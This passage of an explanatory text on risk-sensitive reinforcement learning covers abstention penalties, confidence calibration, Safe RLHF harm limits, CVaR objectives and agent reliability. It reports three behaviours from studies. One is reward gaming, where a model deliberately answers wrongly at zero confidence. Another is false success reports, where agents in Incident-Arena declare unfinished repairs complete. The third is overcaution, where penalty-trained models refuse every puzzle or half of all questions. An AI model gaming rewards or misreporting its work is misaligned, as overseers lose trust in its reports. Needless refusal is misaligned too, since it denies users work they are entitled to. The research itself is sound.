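Kalai and colleagues also show that a model makes some of these errors as soon as it has learned from a large body of text, so grading is not their only cause. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know" instead, but right-or-wrong grading doesn't reward that answer.

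### A penalty that sets a confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a required confidence p with each question. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs p/(1 − p). If the model's answer is correct with probability q, the expected reward for answering is

q − (1 − q) · p/(1 − p) = (q − p)/(1 − p)

This is positive exactly when q is greater than p, so the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds the stated confidence and abstain when it falls short. The penalty is 1 for a required confidence of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

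The break-even formula for collision penalties gives the same rule, with abstaining in place of staying parked and a break-even failure rate of 1 − p. A penalty was a poor substitute for the courier's limit because the gain from crossing the bridge could change. Here a correct answer always earns 1, so the threshold the designer set doesn't change.

Other rewards can still change the confidence threshold for answering. Suppose a developer also gives a reward of 1 for any answer that reads well, whether or not it is correct. If the penalty for an error is 9 and q is the probability of being correct, a well-written answer has a positive expected reward when 1 + q − 9(1 − q) is positive, so the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.8.

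A Markov reward can express this threshold because each question is a separate decision. The model's record on earlier questions doesn't affect whether it should answer the next one, whereas a courier that owes 10 by nightfall has to know how much it has already earned.

### Accuracy over all answered questions

A developer who promises 90% accuracy may mean the average over all answers, which is a different goal. Suppose a model has a 0.99 chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 0.85 chance on the other half.

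| Policy | Questions answered | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only when confidence exceeds 0.9 | 50% | 99% |
| Answer everything | 100% | 92% |

Both policies meet the accuracy target, but the first unnecessarily refuses half of the questions. If the model's confidence estimates are accurate, the confidence rule guarantees an accuracy of at least p, because every answer the model gives has at least that chance of being right. The accuracy can also be well above p.

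In this example, lowering the penalty to 4 solves the problem, because it sets the threshold at 0.8 and the model then answers everything. But the right penalty depends on the mix of questions. If 80% of the questions were the harder kind, answering everything would give only 87.8% accuracy. To answer as many questions as possible at 90% accuracy, the model would have to answer all the easier ones and 45% of the harder ones. No fixed penalty gives that mixture a higher expected reward than every alternative, just as no fixed success reward made the courier split its trips between two routes.

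The choice between the two goals affects who gets the wrong answers. Under the overall target, people who ask the harder questions get a wrong answer 15% of the time, and fewer errors on other people's easy questions offset this. The confidence rule better serves someone about to act on a single answer. A firm that pays the same small amount to correct each error may prefer the overall target.

### Training with a fixed penalty

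Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer does not ensure that it will abstain when it should. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 leading models on questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with stated penalties of up to 100 for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that is right 90% of the time and wrong 10% scores an average of 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 per question, whereas it would score 0 by refusing every question.

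Training with the penalty works much better. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 93% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

An error penalty of 1 removed almost half of the errors and one in a hundred of the correct answers. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lost about seven correct answers for each further error avoided, which is still worthwhile for an owner who considers an error ten times as bad as a correct answer is good.

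They also trained a smaller model on logic puzzles. With an error penalty of 20, it ended up refusing every puzzle and scored 0. The model trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.559 per puzzle when graded with a penalty of 20, so a higher-scoring policy existed, but training with a penalty of 20 had failed to find it. The run with a penalty of 10 nearly ended the same way, refusing 97% of the easier puzzles at one point before the refusal rate fell to about 10%.

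An abstention matters less if another model can answer the question. Mohamadi and colleagues passed each MATH problem from the most cautious model to less cautious ones until one of them answered. The chain answered 90.0% of problems correctly, with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. But its last model was trained without an error penalty and almost never abstains, so about one problem in ten still ends in a wrong answer. The chain is slightly more accurate than that model alone, but it loses most of the cautious models' protection against wrong answers.

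### Why models ignored the stated target

Each penalty in these experiments required its own model. A single model that reads the required confidence from the prompt would be more convenient, but early attempts failed. Mohamadi and colleagues found that such a model responded only weakly to the stated penalty. Explicit Risk Thresholding, an earlier method by Wu and colleagues, put a randomly chosen p in each prompt and used the penalty p/(1 − p), but the trained model behaved the same for every p.

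*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the second failure to the training algorithm, GRPO. GRPO samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose six of eight responses abstain and the other two are wrong.

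| Stated target | Penalty for an error | Error's score after subtracting the mean | After also dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.75 | −1.73 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.75 | −1.73 |

The larger penalty increases the standard deviation by the same factor, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the increase. The model therefore receives the same correction whatever target is in the prompt. This happens in every group with exactly two different rewards, and a group whose rewards are all the same provides no training signal. Groups that contain correct answers, errors and abstentions keep some information about the target, but they were rare and became rarer during training. Sampling 16 responses per question instead of 8 didn't solve the problem.

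He and colleagues therefore leave out the division. Without it, the penalties for high targets dominate training, so the researchers multiply all three rewards by (1 − p)ᵇ. This doesn't move the threshold, because the expected reward for answering is still positive exactly when q exceeds p. At b = 0, the rewards are unchanged. At b = 1, they are 1 − p for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −p for an error, so no penalty exceeds 1.

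He and colleagues raise b gradually from 0 to 1 during training, so that the model learns to distinguish the targets early and training becomes stable later. When b was fixed at 0, the model learned to distinguish the targets but its abstention rate swung sharply, and when b was fixed at 1, it never learned to distinguish them.

### How well the trained model meets its target

He and his colleagues tested the method on eight benchmarks with a 4-billion-parameter model. As the stated target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. The models they trained with older methods hardly changed.

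The model clearly responds to the target, but at the highest target, 0.9, only 81% of its answers are right. A correct answer earns 1 and an error loses 9, so its answers earn 0.81 − 0.19 × 9 = −0.9 each on average. Refusing would have earned 0. The reward therefore does not favour the observed behaviour, and the miss is a failure of training rather than exploitation of the reward.

The size of the misses depends on the questions. The table gives the average shortfall, in percentage points, over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. Exceeding a target counts as zero shortfall.

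| Questions | 4B model: accuracy if it has to answer | 4B model: shortfall | 30B model: shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92% | 0 | 0 |
| HotpotQA (questions about supplied texts) | 68% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 36% | 15.7 | 7.2 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 14% | 25.9 | 20.9 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 5% | 38.1 | 36.8 |
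| All eight benchmarks, questions pooled | 57% | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| All eight benchmarks, weighted equally | 47% | 11.4 | 8.3 |

The larger model almost always meets its target when all the questions are pooled, but the easy benchmarks contain many questions and make up for the hard ones, as in the example with two kinds of question. On SimpleQA-Verified, the smaller model's shortfall implies that only about 8% of its answers were right, averaged over targets from 0.1 to 0.9. A user who asked for 90% confidence and got an answer to such a question would be badly misled.

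The training data consisted of mathematics problems and questions about supplied texts, so the model had little practice at judging its own memory for facts. This may explain why it did worst at this. He and colleagues also trained each configuration only once.

The results were better on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The model's abstention rate rose steadily as the target increased in steps of 0.01, even up to 0.95, although the training targets stopped at 0.9. Wrong answers decreased much faster than correct ones, so the model was mostly refusing questions it would have got wrong.

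### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can instead state its confidence c with each answer, and users can ignore answers whose confidence is too low for them. Training a model to do this requires a reward for honest confidence, and a badly chosen reward encourages deliberate errors.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compare several such rewards. With y = 1 for a correct answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, one family is

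reward = y − k(c − y)²

The last term is the squared error of the stated confidence, and k sets its weight. If a model's answer is right with probability q and it reports c = q, its expected reward is q − kq(1 − q). If it gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and reports c = 0, its reward is 0. With k = 1, the honest answer has an expected reward of q², which is never below 0. With k = 2, the honest answer has an expected reward of q(2q − 1), which is negative when q is between 0 and ½, so the model gets a higher expected reward on these hard questions by deliberately answering wrongly with a confidence of 0.

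Tan and colleagues removed some of the supplied texts from HotpotQA and trained a small model on this modified version. The table shows how often the model's answers were correct.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Squared error alone, no reward for correctness | 0% | 0% | 0% |

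The loss at k = 2 was proportionally largest on the hard questions, as the calculation predicts. By the end of training, the model sometimes exploited the reward, which favours giving up over an honest attempt, by replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Training does not always produce this behaviour. On one set of mathematics problems, k = 2 made almost no difference, although the model solved only 32% of the hard ones. On another, accuracy fell to nearly zero even on easy problems.

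A user with threshold p accepts the answer if p is at most c. The confidence rule with b = 1 scores an accepted answer as y − p. Adding up these scores over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives cy − c²/2, and He and colleagues point out that twice this total is the reward with k = 1. Training on that reward therefore prepares the model for users with every possible threshold.

The model that He and colleagues trained this way gave its confidence only in multiples of 0.1, so a user who chose a threshold of 0.85 would have got the same answers as one who chose 0.9.

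### Limits on average harm

For harmful text, developers often start from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains on its scores. Safe RLHF, a method by Dai and colleagues, learns two scores, one for helpfulness and one for harm. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, state its objective as

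maximise expected helpfulness, subject to expected harm ≤ d

A learned penalty weight enforces the limit, as in the robot tasks with a cost budget. The average runs over all prompts and responses.

This limit protects against severe harm even less than the robots' budget did. A robot's costs can't be negative, so a low average also limits how bad the worst episodes can be. Safe RLHF's harm scores can be negative, with safer responses scoring lower, so safe responses can offset harmful ones and a low average doesn't limit how bad the worst responses can be. Suppose the limit is −10, and 95 responses in 100 score −12 while the other 5 score +28, for an average of exactly −10. If the model makes the 95 safe responses slightly safer, at −14, the 5 harmful ones can rise to +66 without breaking the limit.

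Pandit and colleagues replace the learned weight with a fixed penalty that applies only when average harm exceeds the limit. They prove that a large enough penalty keeps the excess within any chosen margin. This guarantee also applies to average harm, despite the word "certifiable", and they acknowledge that it doesn't cover individual responses.

They also point out that Safe RLHF's harm score comes partly from comparisons, so it can rate a harmless response as unsafe merely because people judged another one even safer. The harm model also gave a score of 0.70, meaning unsafe, to a response that refused to help someone get into government databases and called the idea dangerous and unethical. Such errors affect any limit on harm, whether on the average or the tail.

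### Comparing the whole distribution of harm

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes RAD, a method that compares the trained model's harm scores with those of a reference model, usually the model before this training. Ideally, the trained model would have first-order stochastic dominance over the reference model, meaning that it is at least as safe at every quantile. For example, neither its median harm score nor its 99th-percentile score would be higher than the reference model's.

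The constraint that RAD actually imposes is weaker. If Q(u) is the harm score at quantile u, it requires

average over u of max(Q_reference(u) − Q_new(u), 0) ≥ κ

This adds up the improvements and ignores every quantile that got worse. A model can therefore satisfy it by improving mild cases, even if severe ones get worse. Suppose κ is 10, the value Chittepu and colleagues use.

| | Harm score of 90% of responses | Harm score of the other 10% | Average |
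|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| New model | −12 | 200 | 9.2 |

The improvement is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so the new model meets the constraint even though its worst tenth is ten times as harmful as before. Its average harm is also higher, so it would have violated Safe RLHF's limit. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee of lower risk holds in full only if no quantile gets worse. They report that any worsening typically approaches zero near the end of training, but the constraint doesn't enforce this.

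RAD can also give some quantiles more weight than others. It targets CVaR when all the weight is on the worst share of responses. Chittepu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model three times with each version. They used the harm model to classify responses as safe or unsafe. They also ran a separate test on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, and used another language model to pick the less harmful response in each pair.

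| Method | Safe responses | HarmBench: less harmful than Safe RLHF | HarmBench: more harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, VaR weights | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. With equal weights, RAD was no better than Safe RLHF. The versions that emphasise the tail did somewhat better, though the CVaR version's lead on HarmBench was smaller than the variation between training runs.

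The CVaR version shows the expected trade-off. It reduced its measure of tail harm about 1.7 times as much as Safe RLHF did, but reduced average harm about 9% less. The reward model, which scores helpfulness, also rated its responses below Safe RLHF's more often than not. Safe RLHF did not make tail harm worse, so these runs did not exploit the gap in the constraint. The comparison for the version with equal weights covers only average harm, so it doesn't show how tail harm changed.

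### Training on the worst responses

Another approach is to train on CVaR directly. Risk-averse RLHF, by Chaudhary and colleagues, maximises the average score of the worst fraction α of the responses the model might give to each prompt. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends this method so that users can choose α when they run the model.

They tested models with only 70 million parameters on several tasks. The table shows the average score over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of responses, and higher scores are better.

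| Task | Training | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Avoiding harm | α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Avoiding harm | adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 |
| Positive film reviews | α = 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Positive film reviews | α = 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Positive film reviews | adjustable α | 0.67 | 0.90 |

For the film reviews, training on the worst tenth improved the tail and lowered the broader average, although scores varied widely between runs. On the harm task, it improved both, so the model trained at α = 0.9 probably hadn't found the best policy for its own objective. The harm task rewarded only harmlessness, so its scores don't measure whether the models remained useful.

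Another limitation is that the objective takes the worst responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts. It therefore guards against an occasional bad response to an ordinary prompt, but gives no extra weight to a prompt that reliably produces bad responses. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always produces a dangerous response and the others never do. Every response to that prompt is equally bad, so the worst tenth are no worse than the average, and averaging over all 1,000 prompts dilutes the harm. RAD's CVaR version pools responses to all prompts, so it would count that prompt's responses in the tail.

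### Average success and repeated success

When a language model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps, developers usually report the share of attempts that succeed. Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose agent A solves the same 80% of tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest, while agent B has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Each agent tries every task eight times.

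| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks solved on all eight attempts | 80% | 17% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 80% | 99.9997% |

Agent B's 17% is 0.8⁸. If attempts are independent, any agent whose chance of success averages 80% across tasks has an expected score between A's and B's on the second measure, so the average alone is a poor guide to reliability. A is better for a job that must work every night, provided the owner first finds out which tasks it can do. B is better when someone can easily check each result and try again after a failure.

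Training on average success gives no extra reward for reliability. Raising the success rate on one task from 50% to 60% counts as much as raising it on another from 90% to 100%. But the first change raises the chance of eight successes in a row from 0.4% to 1.7%, while the second raises it from 43% to 100%. A developer could treat eight attempts as one episode and give a reward only if all of them succeed, but after one failure the remaining attempts could not affect the reward.

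Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, measured how well recent agents repair broken software systems. They ran 3,000 trials on 20 tasks, with ten combinations of model and supporting software at several levels of reasoning effort. Each configuration tried each task three times at each level, and the best configuration succeeded in 64.3% of its trials. With that average, it could have solved anywhere from 0 to 64% of the tasks on all three attempts. An agent that succeeded on exactly two of three attempts at every task would average 67% without solving any task all three times.

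The benchmark does test whether a single repair lasts. After the agent finishes, a program sends new traffic to the system and restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again. In 782 of the 1,948 failed trials, a change was in place when the agent declared the repair complete but didn't survive the restart or the next trigger. A test that checked only the system's settings when the agent stopped would have missed these failures.

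In 1,638 trials, the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but only 59% of these trials succeeded. About half of the rest failed because the agent stopped before the system had recovered. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety rule, often by changing something again after fixing it.

Agents also rarely recognised that a repair was incomplete. On tasks with several faults, they carried out only part of the reference solution in 595 trials. They declared the repair complete in 549 of these trials, but only 15 of the 595 passed. The benchmark gives no credit for reporting that a repair is unfinished, so falsely claiming success carries no penalty, just as a wrong guess carries none on a test graded right or wrong.

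More reasoning improved the success rate only a little. Among the eight models with five effort settings, it rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of a trial rose 2.3-fold.

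## Putting the running total in the state, and other repairs

A designer can make an agent pursue many risk goals exactly by adding the running total, the reward or cost collected so far in the episode, to the agent's state and basing its final reward on that total. A return target needs only this change. VaR, CVaR and mean minus variance also need a search over one extra number. The larger state can make planning and learning much harder. Exponential utility doesn't need the larger state, and policies computed for it can approximate other goals.

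### Counting down to a target

In the errand example, the courier first earns 0 or 5, then chooses between a sure 5 by road and an even chance of 11 or 0 over the bridge. The designer can store the running total as the amount x that the courier still needs, subtracting each payment as it comes in. As before, the courier gets a reward of 1 at nightfall for meeting the target, which here means x is 0 or less, so expected return equals the probability of success.

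Planning works backwards from nightfall. If V(state, x) is the best achievable probability of success, then

V(state, x) = max over actions of E[V(next state, x − reward)]

At the depot, this gives:

| Amount still needed | Best route | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | Road | 1 |
| More than 5, up to 11 | Bridge | 0.5 |
| More than 11 | Either | 0 |

Before the errand, V is the average of the depot's values for x and x − 5. For a target of 10, that gives the 0.75 found earlier. For a target of 16, it gives ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.25. The owner can change the target every morning without planning again, because only the starting value of x changes.

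Farhi (2025) uses this construction in *R2L* so that ordinary algorithms such as Q-learning can maximise the probability of reaching a target. The main application is routing, where a driver wants the best chance of arriving within a time budget instead of the shortest average trip. If rewards are discounted, the agent must also divide the remaining amount by γ after each step. A courier that needs 10 and earns 2 at γ = 0.9 still needs 8/0.9, or about 8.9, because later rewards count for less.

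The computation needed for planning depends on how many different totals can occur. As with variance, planning stays manageable if all payments are small whole numbers, but payments with arbitrary decimals can produce exponentially many totals. Rounding reduces the number of totals, but a rounded total can reach the target when the courier is still slightly short. Marthe and colleagues note that results with rounded totals are not always satisfactory.

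### Raising the VaR one target at a time

A policy's VaR is above a given level exactly when its probability of finishing at or below that level is less than α. Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, use this fact to turn VaR into a series of target problems. For the errand example at α = 0.3, their method works as follows:

1. Start with a simple policy, such as always taking the road. The total is 5 or 10 with equal chance, so the VaR is 5.
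2. Find the policy least likely to finish at or below 5. It takes the bridge after a 0 and the road after a 5, and it finishes at or below 5 in 25% of episodes.
3. Since 25% is less than 30%, switch to this policy. Its VaR is 10.
4. Look for a policy that finishes at or below 10 in less than 30% of episodes. The lowest possible share is 50%, so no policy has a higher VaR and the search ends.

Every switch strictly raises the VaR and there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the method always ends at the best one. Trying every possible level would be impractical because the number of levels can grow exponentially with episode length. Xia and Pan's method skips most levels, but in each round it still has to plan for every total the agent might have.

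An owner may instead care about the VaR of individual rewards over an endless run, such as the hourly output of a power plant. Xia and Pan show that the agent then needs no running total, because the share of hours at or below a given output is an ordinary average.

### Searching for the CVaR level

For CVaR, designers use a formula by the mathematicians Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev. With G for the return,

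CVaR = max over b of ( b − E[max(b − G, 0)] / α )

The term inside the expectation is the shortfall, the amount by which the return falls below a level b. For the bridge alone, the expected shortfall is b/2 for any b between 0 and 11. At α = 0.6, the formula therefore gives b − b/1.2 = b/6, which is highest at b = 11, where it equals the 1.83 found earlier. The b that maximizes the formula is always the VaR, which is 11 here.

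Once b is fixed, the payment depends only on the final total, so an agent that sees its total can maximise it as an ordinary reward. The designer then compares the results for different levels. For the errand example at α = 0.9:

| b | Route after a 0 | Route after a 5 | Expected shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Road | Either | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | Either | Road | 2.5 | 7.22 |
| 11 | Bridge | Road | 3.25 | 7.39 |
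| 15 | Bridge | Either | 7.25 | 6.94 |
| 16 | Bridge | Bridge | 8 | 7.11 |

The best score, 7.39, is the highest CVaR that any policy achieves here. But the scores have a second, lower peak of 7.11 at b = 16. A search that started there and moved b in small steps would get no further, because every small step lowers the score. The score for a single policy has only one peak. The second appears because the best policy changes with b.

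Searching a grid over the whole range avoids this trap. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, combine such a grid with a planner that covers every b at once, since b only sets where the running total starts. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 lowers the CVaR by at most 0.1. Errors in the estimated shortfall matter more, because the formula divides them by α. At α = 0.05, an error of 0.1 can lower the CVaR by 2. The paper's printed bound omits this factor of 1/α. The designer also has to choose the ends of the grid, which is easy only if the lowest and highest possible returns are known.

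### Replacing the squared mean

Variance poses a different difficulty. It contains the square of the mean return, which belongs to the policy as a whole, so no payment for a single episode can supply it. An auxiliary number y takes its place:

mean − λ × variance = max over y of E[G − λ(G − y)²]

The maximum is at the policy's own mean. For a fixed y, the payment again depends only on the final total. Completing the square shows that the agent should make the squared distance between G and y + 1/(2λ) as small as it can.

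Xia and Yu's algorithm resets y to the current policy's mean in each round, so it can stall at a local optimum. In the two-payment example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent receives 0 or 1 and then chooses 0 or 1. With λ = 3, an agent that always chooses 1 has a mean of 1.5, so it should aim for a total of 1.67. After a first payment of 1, a total of 2 is closer to this target than 1 is, so the agent keeps choosing 1 and the search ends with a score of 0.75. If the search starts at y = 1 instead, the agent aims for 1.17, always brings its total to 1 and scores 1.

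A grid over y avoids the stall, and it can be coarse. With spacing δ, the loss is at most λδ²/4, which is 0.0075 for λ = 3 and δ = 0.1. Planning for every possible total still takes the most computation, and because the problem is NP-hard, no known method avoids this in general.

### Which objectives the method covers

Ávila Pires and colleagues studied which goals a planner can optimise once the state includes the running total. Their planner keeps the whole distribution of future returns for each state and total. It works if an option that is at least as good as another in every situation remains so when those situations are mixed, and if multiplying all returns by the discount factor never reverses a preference. For endless episodes, their proof also requires that a small change in the returns changes the score only slightly.

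| Final payment depends on | Limited length, no discount | Limited length, with discount | Endless, with discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| The return, its distance from a target, or its shortfall (for CVaR) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the return exceeds a target, or its squared distance from one (for variance) | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Exponential utility | Yes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

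Suppose an agent needs a return above 0 in an episode with no time limit. At each step, it can either take a reward of 1 and finish, or wait. Waiting one more step does no harm as long as the agent takes the reward later, so the two actions tie at every step. If the planner always breaks the tie in favour of waiting, the agent waits forever and fails.

For nearly all these goals, the designer can also spread the final reward over the episode. Each step's reward is then the change in the final reward the agent would get if the episode ended there. If the agent should collect exactly three apples, each of the first three gives +1 and every further apple gives −1. This gives the agent earlier feedback than a single reward at the end.

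The planner can even handle a few goals that no reward expresses. In episodes of limited length without discounting, one such goal is "the return must never be negative, and any chance of a negative return is equally unacceptable". The planner cannot optimise CVaR directly, because CVaR fails the condition on mixtures, but the search over b makes CVaR manageable.

Ávila Pires and colleagues also built a neural-network agent on these principles and tested it in small grid worlds, training it 30 times for each test. In the CVaR test, one corner gave a certain reward of 1. Another gave 3, but the squares beside it subtracted 2 half of the time. The same trained agent went to the safe corner when α was small, and more often to the risky corner as α rose. Even with bad luck, the agent earned about 1 by going to the risky corner, almost exactly what it earned at the safe one. The test therefore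 shows that the agent responds to α, but not that it avoids severe losses.

Some episodes returned 0, a poor result at any α. The researchers attribute this to estimation errors that made every action appear to have no shortfall, so the agent moved at random. Meanwhile, discounting kept raising the amount the agent needed from later rewards, until it could no longer reach the level.

In the video game Pong, they asked the agent for a particular discounted score difference instead of the highest one. It averaged 1.90 for a target of 2 and −2.06 for a target of −2, but only 2.26 for a target of 4, probably because its training data contained too few games like that. Two adjustments were important:

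- The running total doesn't affect how the ball moves, so the researchers could reuse each recorded step with many different totals. Without this relabelling, they could not reproduce their results.
- They cut episodes from 30 minutes to 25 seconds. With their discount, a point scored after 25 seconds changed the return by only 0.32, so later play hardly affected the goal.

### Penalties once the agent can see its costs

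A designer who wants to limit costs can also make the penalty depend on the running total. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and penalizes the agent only in episodes whose total cost D exceeds a limit c. The size of the penalty determines which kind of limit the agent follows.

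If the penalty for exceeding c is a fixed amount, the agent maximises its expected return minus that amount times the probability of exceeding c. Jiang and colleagues prove that the resulting policy also has the highest expected return under a quantile limit, P(D > c) ≤ α, for some α. The result holds when α is the probability that this policy exceeds c. If another policy exceeded c no more often and had a higher expected return, its expected return minus the penalty term would also be higher, so the first policy would not have been the maximum.

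However, the designer chooses the charge, which then determines α. For the courier that could deliver safely or with an 80% success rate, no fixed charge produced a success rate of 90%, and adding the running total to the state doesn't change that. A designer who wants α = 0.05 has to raise the charge until the failure rate is low enough, and the rate may end up well below 5%.

If the charge is proportional to the excess, λ(D − c), the policy is optimal for a limit on the expected excess over c. Jiang and colleagues call this a CVaR limit, but it is not a limit on the average cost of the worst share α of episodes. It does imply one. By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, turned round for costs,

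CVaR of cost ≤ c + (expected excess over c) / α

With c = 25 and an expected excess of 0.5, the worst tenth of episodes cost at most 30 on average.

Jiang and colleagues also give a penalty that is guaranteed to be large enough. Suppose the best return without any limit is 100, the best return of a policy that never exceeds c = 25 is 80, and α is 0.05. If the penalty for exceeding the limit is 16 times the episode's total cost, each such episode lowers the agent's return by more than 400. Exceeding the limit in over 5% of episodes would therefore lower its average return by more than 20, the most it could gain by doing so. Setting this penalty requires knowing both returns in advance, and the penalty tends to make the agent more cautious than necessary.

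In an 8 × 8 grid world with pits, their two agents kept the average cost within its limit after about 1,000 episodes, while two competing methods did not. On a simulated motorway merge with a limit on the excess, their agent did slightly better than WCSAC. They ran no experiments with a quantile limit. Tetteh and Fleming's robot navigation agents failed even though they could observe their budget, so the method's success in simple environments may not carry over to harder ones.

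The penalty weight also needs tuning for each environment. An experiment by Ávila Pires and colleagues suggests one reason. Their agent had to finish quickly while keeping its total at or above a floor. With a floor of 0, the best behaviour took five steps, and raising the weight on shortfalls from 50 to 500 should hardly have changed it. But the average episode grew from 5.9 steps to 12.1. The researchers think the larger weight magnified small errors in the agent's estimates of the shortfall.

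### Exponential utility without a running total

One family of cautious goals needs no larger state. Exponential utility scores a policy by

U = (1/β) · log E[e^(βG)]

A negative β makes the agent cautious, and as β approaches 0, the score U approaches the mean return. If returns follow a normal distribution, U equals the mean plus β/2 times the variance.

The running total is unnecessary because an exponential turns sums into products. If the agent has already earned r and will earn G from here on, then

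e^(β(r + G)) = e^(βr) · e^(βG)

Past reward multiplies every option by the same factor, so it can't change which option is best. At β = −0.1, the road's sure 5 is worth 5 to the courier and the bridge is worth 4.06. After an errand that paid 5, they are worth 10 and 9.06, so the courier takes the road either way. Because past reward doesn't affect the choice, a planner can work backwards one step at a time, as it does for expected return.

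This also limits what exponential utility can express. No β makes the courier take the bridge after a 0 and the road after a 5, so maximizing exponential utility never produces the policy that reaches 10 in 75% of episodes.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that exponential utility stands alone beside the mean. Among objectives that change continuously with the distribution of returns, a planner can optimise only these two exactly without enlarging the state, apart from objectives that rank policies identically. Any such objective must satisfy two requirements:

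- The independence axiom must hold, because the agent chooses its action in each possible next state separately.
- Adding the same amount to two gambles must not reverse their order, because the agent doesn't know what it has already earned.

The first requirement leaves only expected utilities, and the second narrows these to the linear and exponential ones. Tracking the whole distribution of future returns does not remove this restriction. A planner can compute the variance of a given policy step by step, but it can't find the policy with the best trade-off between mean and variance that way.

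The result applies to undiscounted episodes of limited length. With a discount, the exponential becomes e^(βr) · e^(βγG), so the agent must use βγ instead of β at the next step, βγ² at the step after that, and so on. It must therefore keep track of the time step, though still not the running total, and it becomes less cautious as the episode goes on.

### Choosing among all exponential policies

Few owners can say which β they want, so Marthe and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, compute the best policy for every β in a range and choose among them afterwards. This is feasible because the best policy stays the same over intervals of β. At any β, the gap between the best and second-best actions gives a distance over which the best policy can't change, so their algorithm can jump that far before checking again. In their example it needed up to 15 times fewer evaluations than a regular grid. For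 the shop that reorders stock at ten steps, it found 20 policies.

They offer two ways to pick a policy for a threshold T. One uses the Chernoff bound, which holds for any negative β:

P(G ≤ T) ≤ E[e^(β(G − T))]

The right-hand side is a bound because the exponential is never negative and is at least 1 whenever G ≤ T. Each exponential policy minimises this bound for its own β, so the designer picks the β with the lowest bound. The designer can instead compute P(G ≤ T) directly for each of the 20 policies and pick the policy with the lowest probability.

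The table shows how many episodes in a million finish at or below the threshold. The threshold is a fraction of the highest possible mean profit.

| Policy | Threshold ¼ of mean | Threshold ⅓ of mean | Threshold ½ of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected profit | 111 | 424 | 5,730 |
| Exponential, chosen by Chernoff bound | 23 | 118 | 3,280 |
| Exponential, chosen directly | 13 | 84 | 3,260 |
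| True optimum, with running total | 0.6 | 8 | 785 |

Choosing directly is simpler than using the bound and gives better results. At the lowest threshold, its failure rate is about a ninth of that of the policy with the highest expected profit. But the true optimum is another 20 times better, and at the highest threshold it is still four times better. In the shop, profit varies a lot at every step, so knowing the running total is valuable. Marthe and colleagues report that the gap can be insignificant in tasks where rewards are rare.

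The gains in CVaR were smaller. At α = 0.05, the best exponential policy had a CVaR of 32.5, compared with 31.5 for the policy with the highest expected profit. The method also requires a known model of the environment, and the researchers leave learning from experience to future work.

### Applying a risk measure afresh at every step

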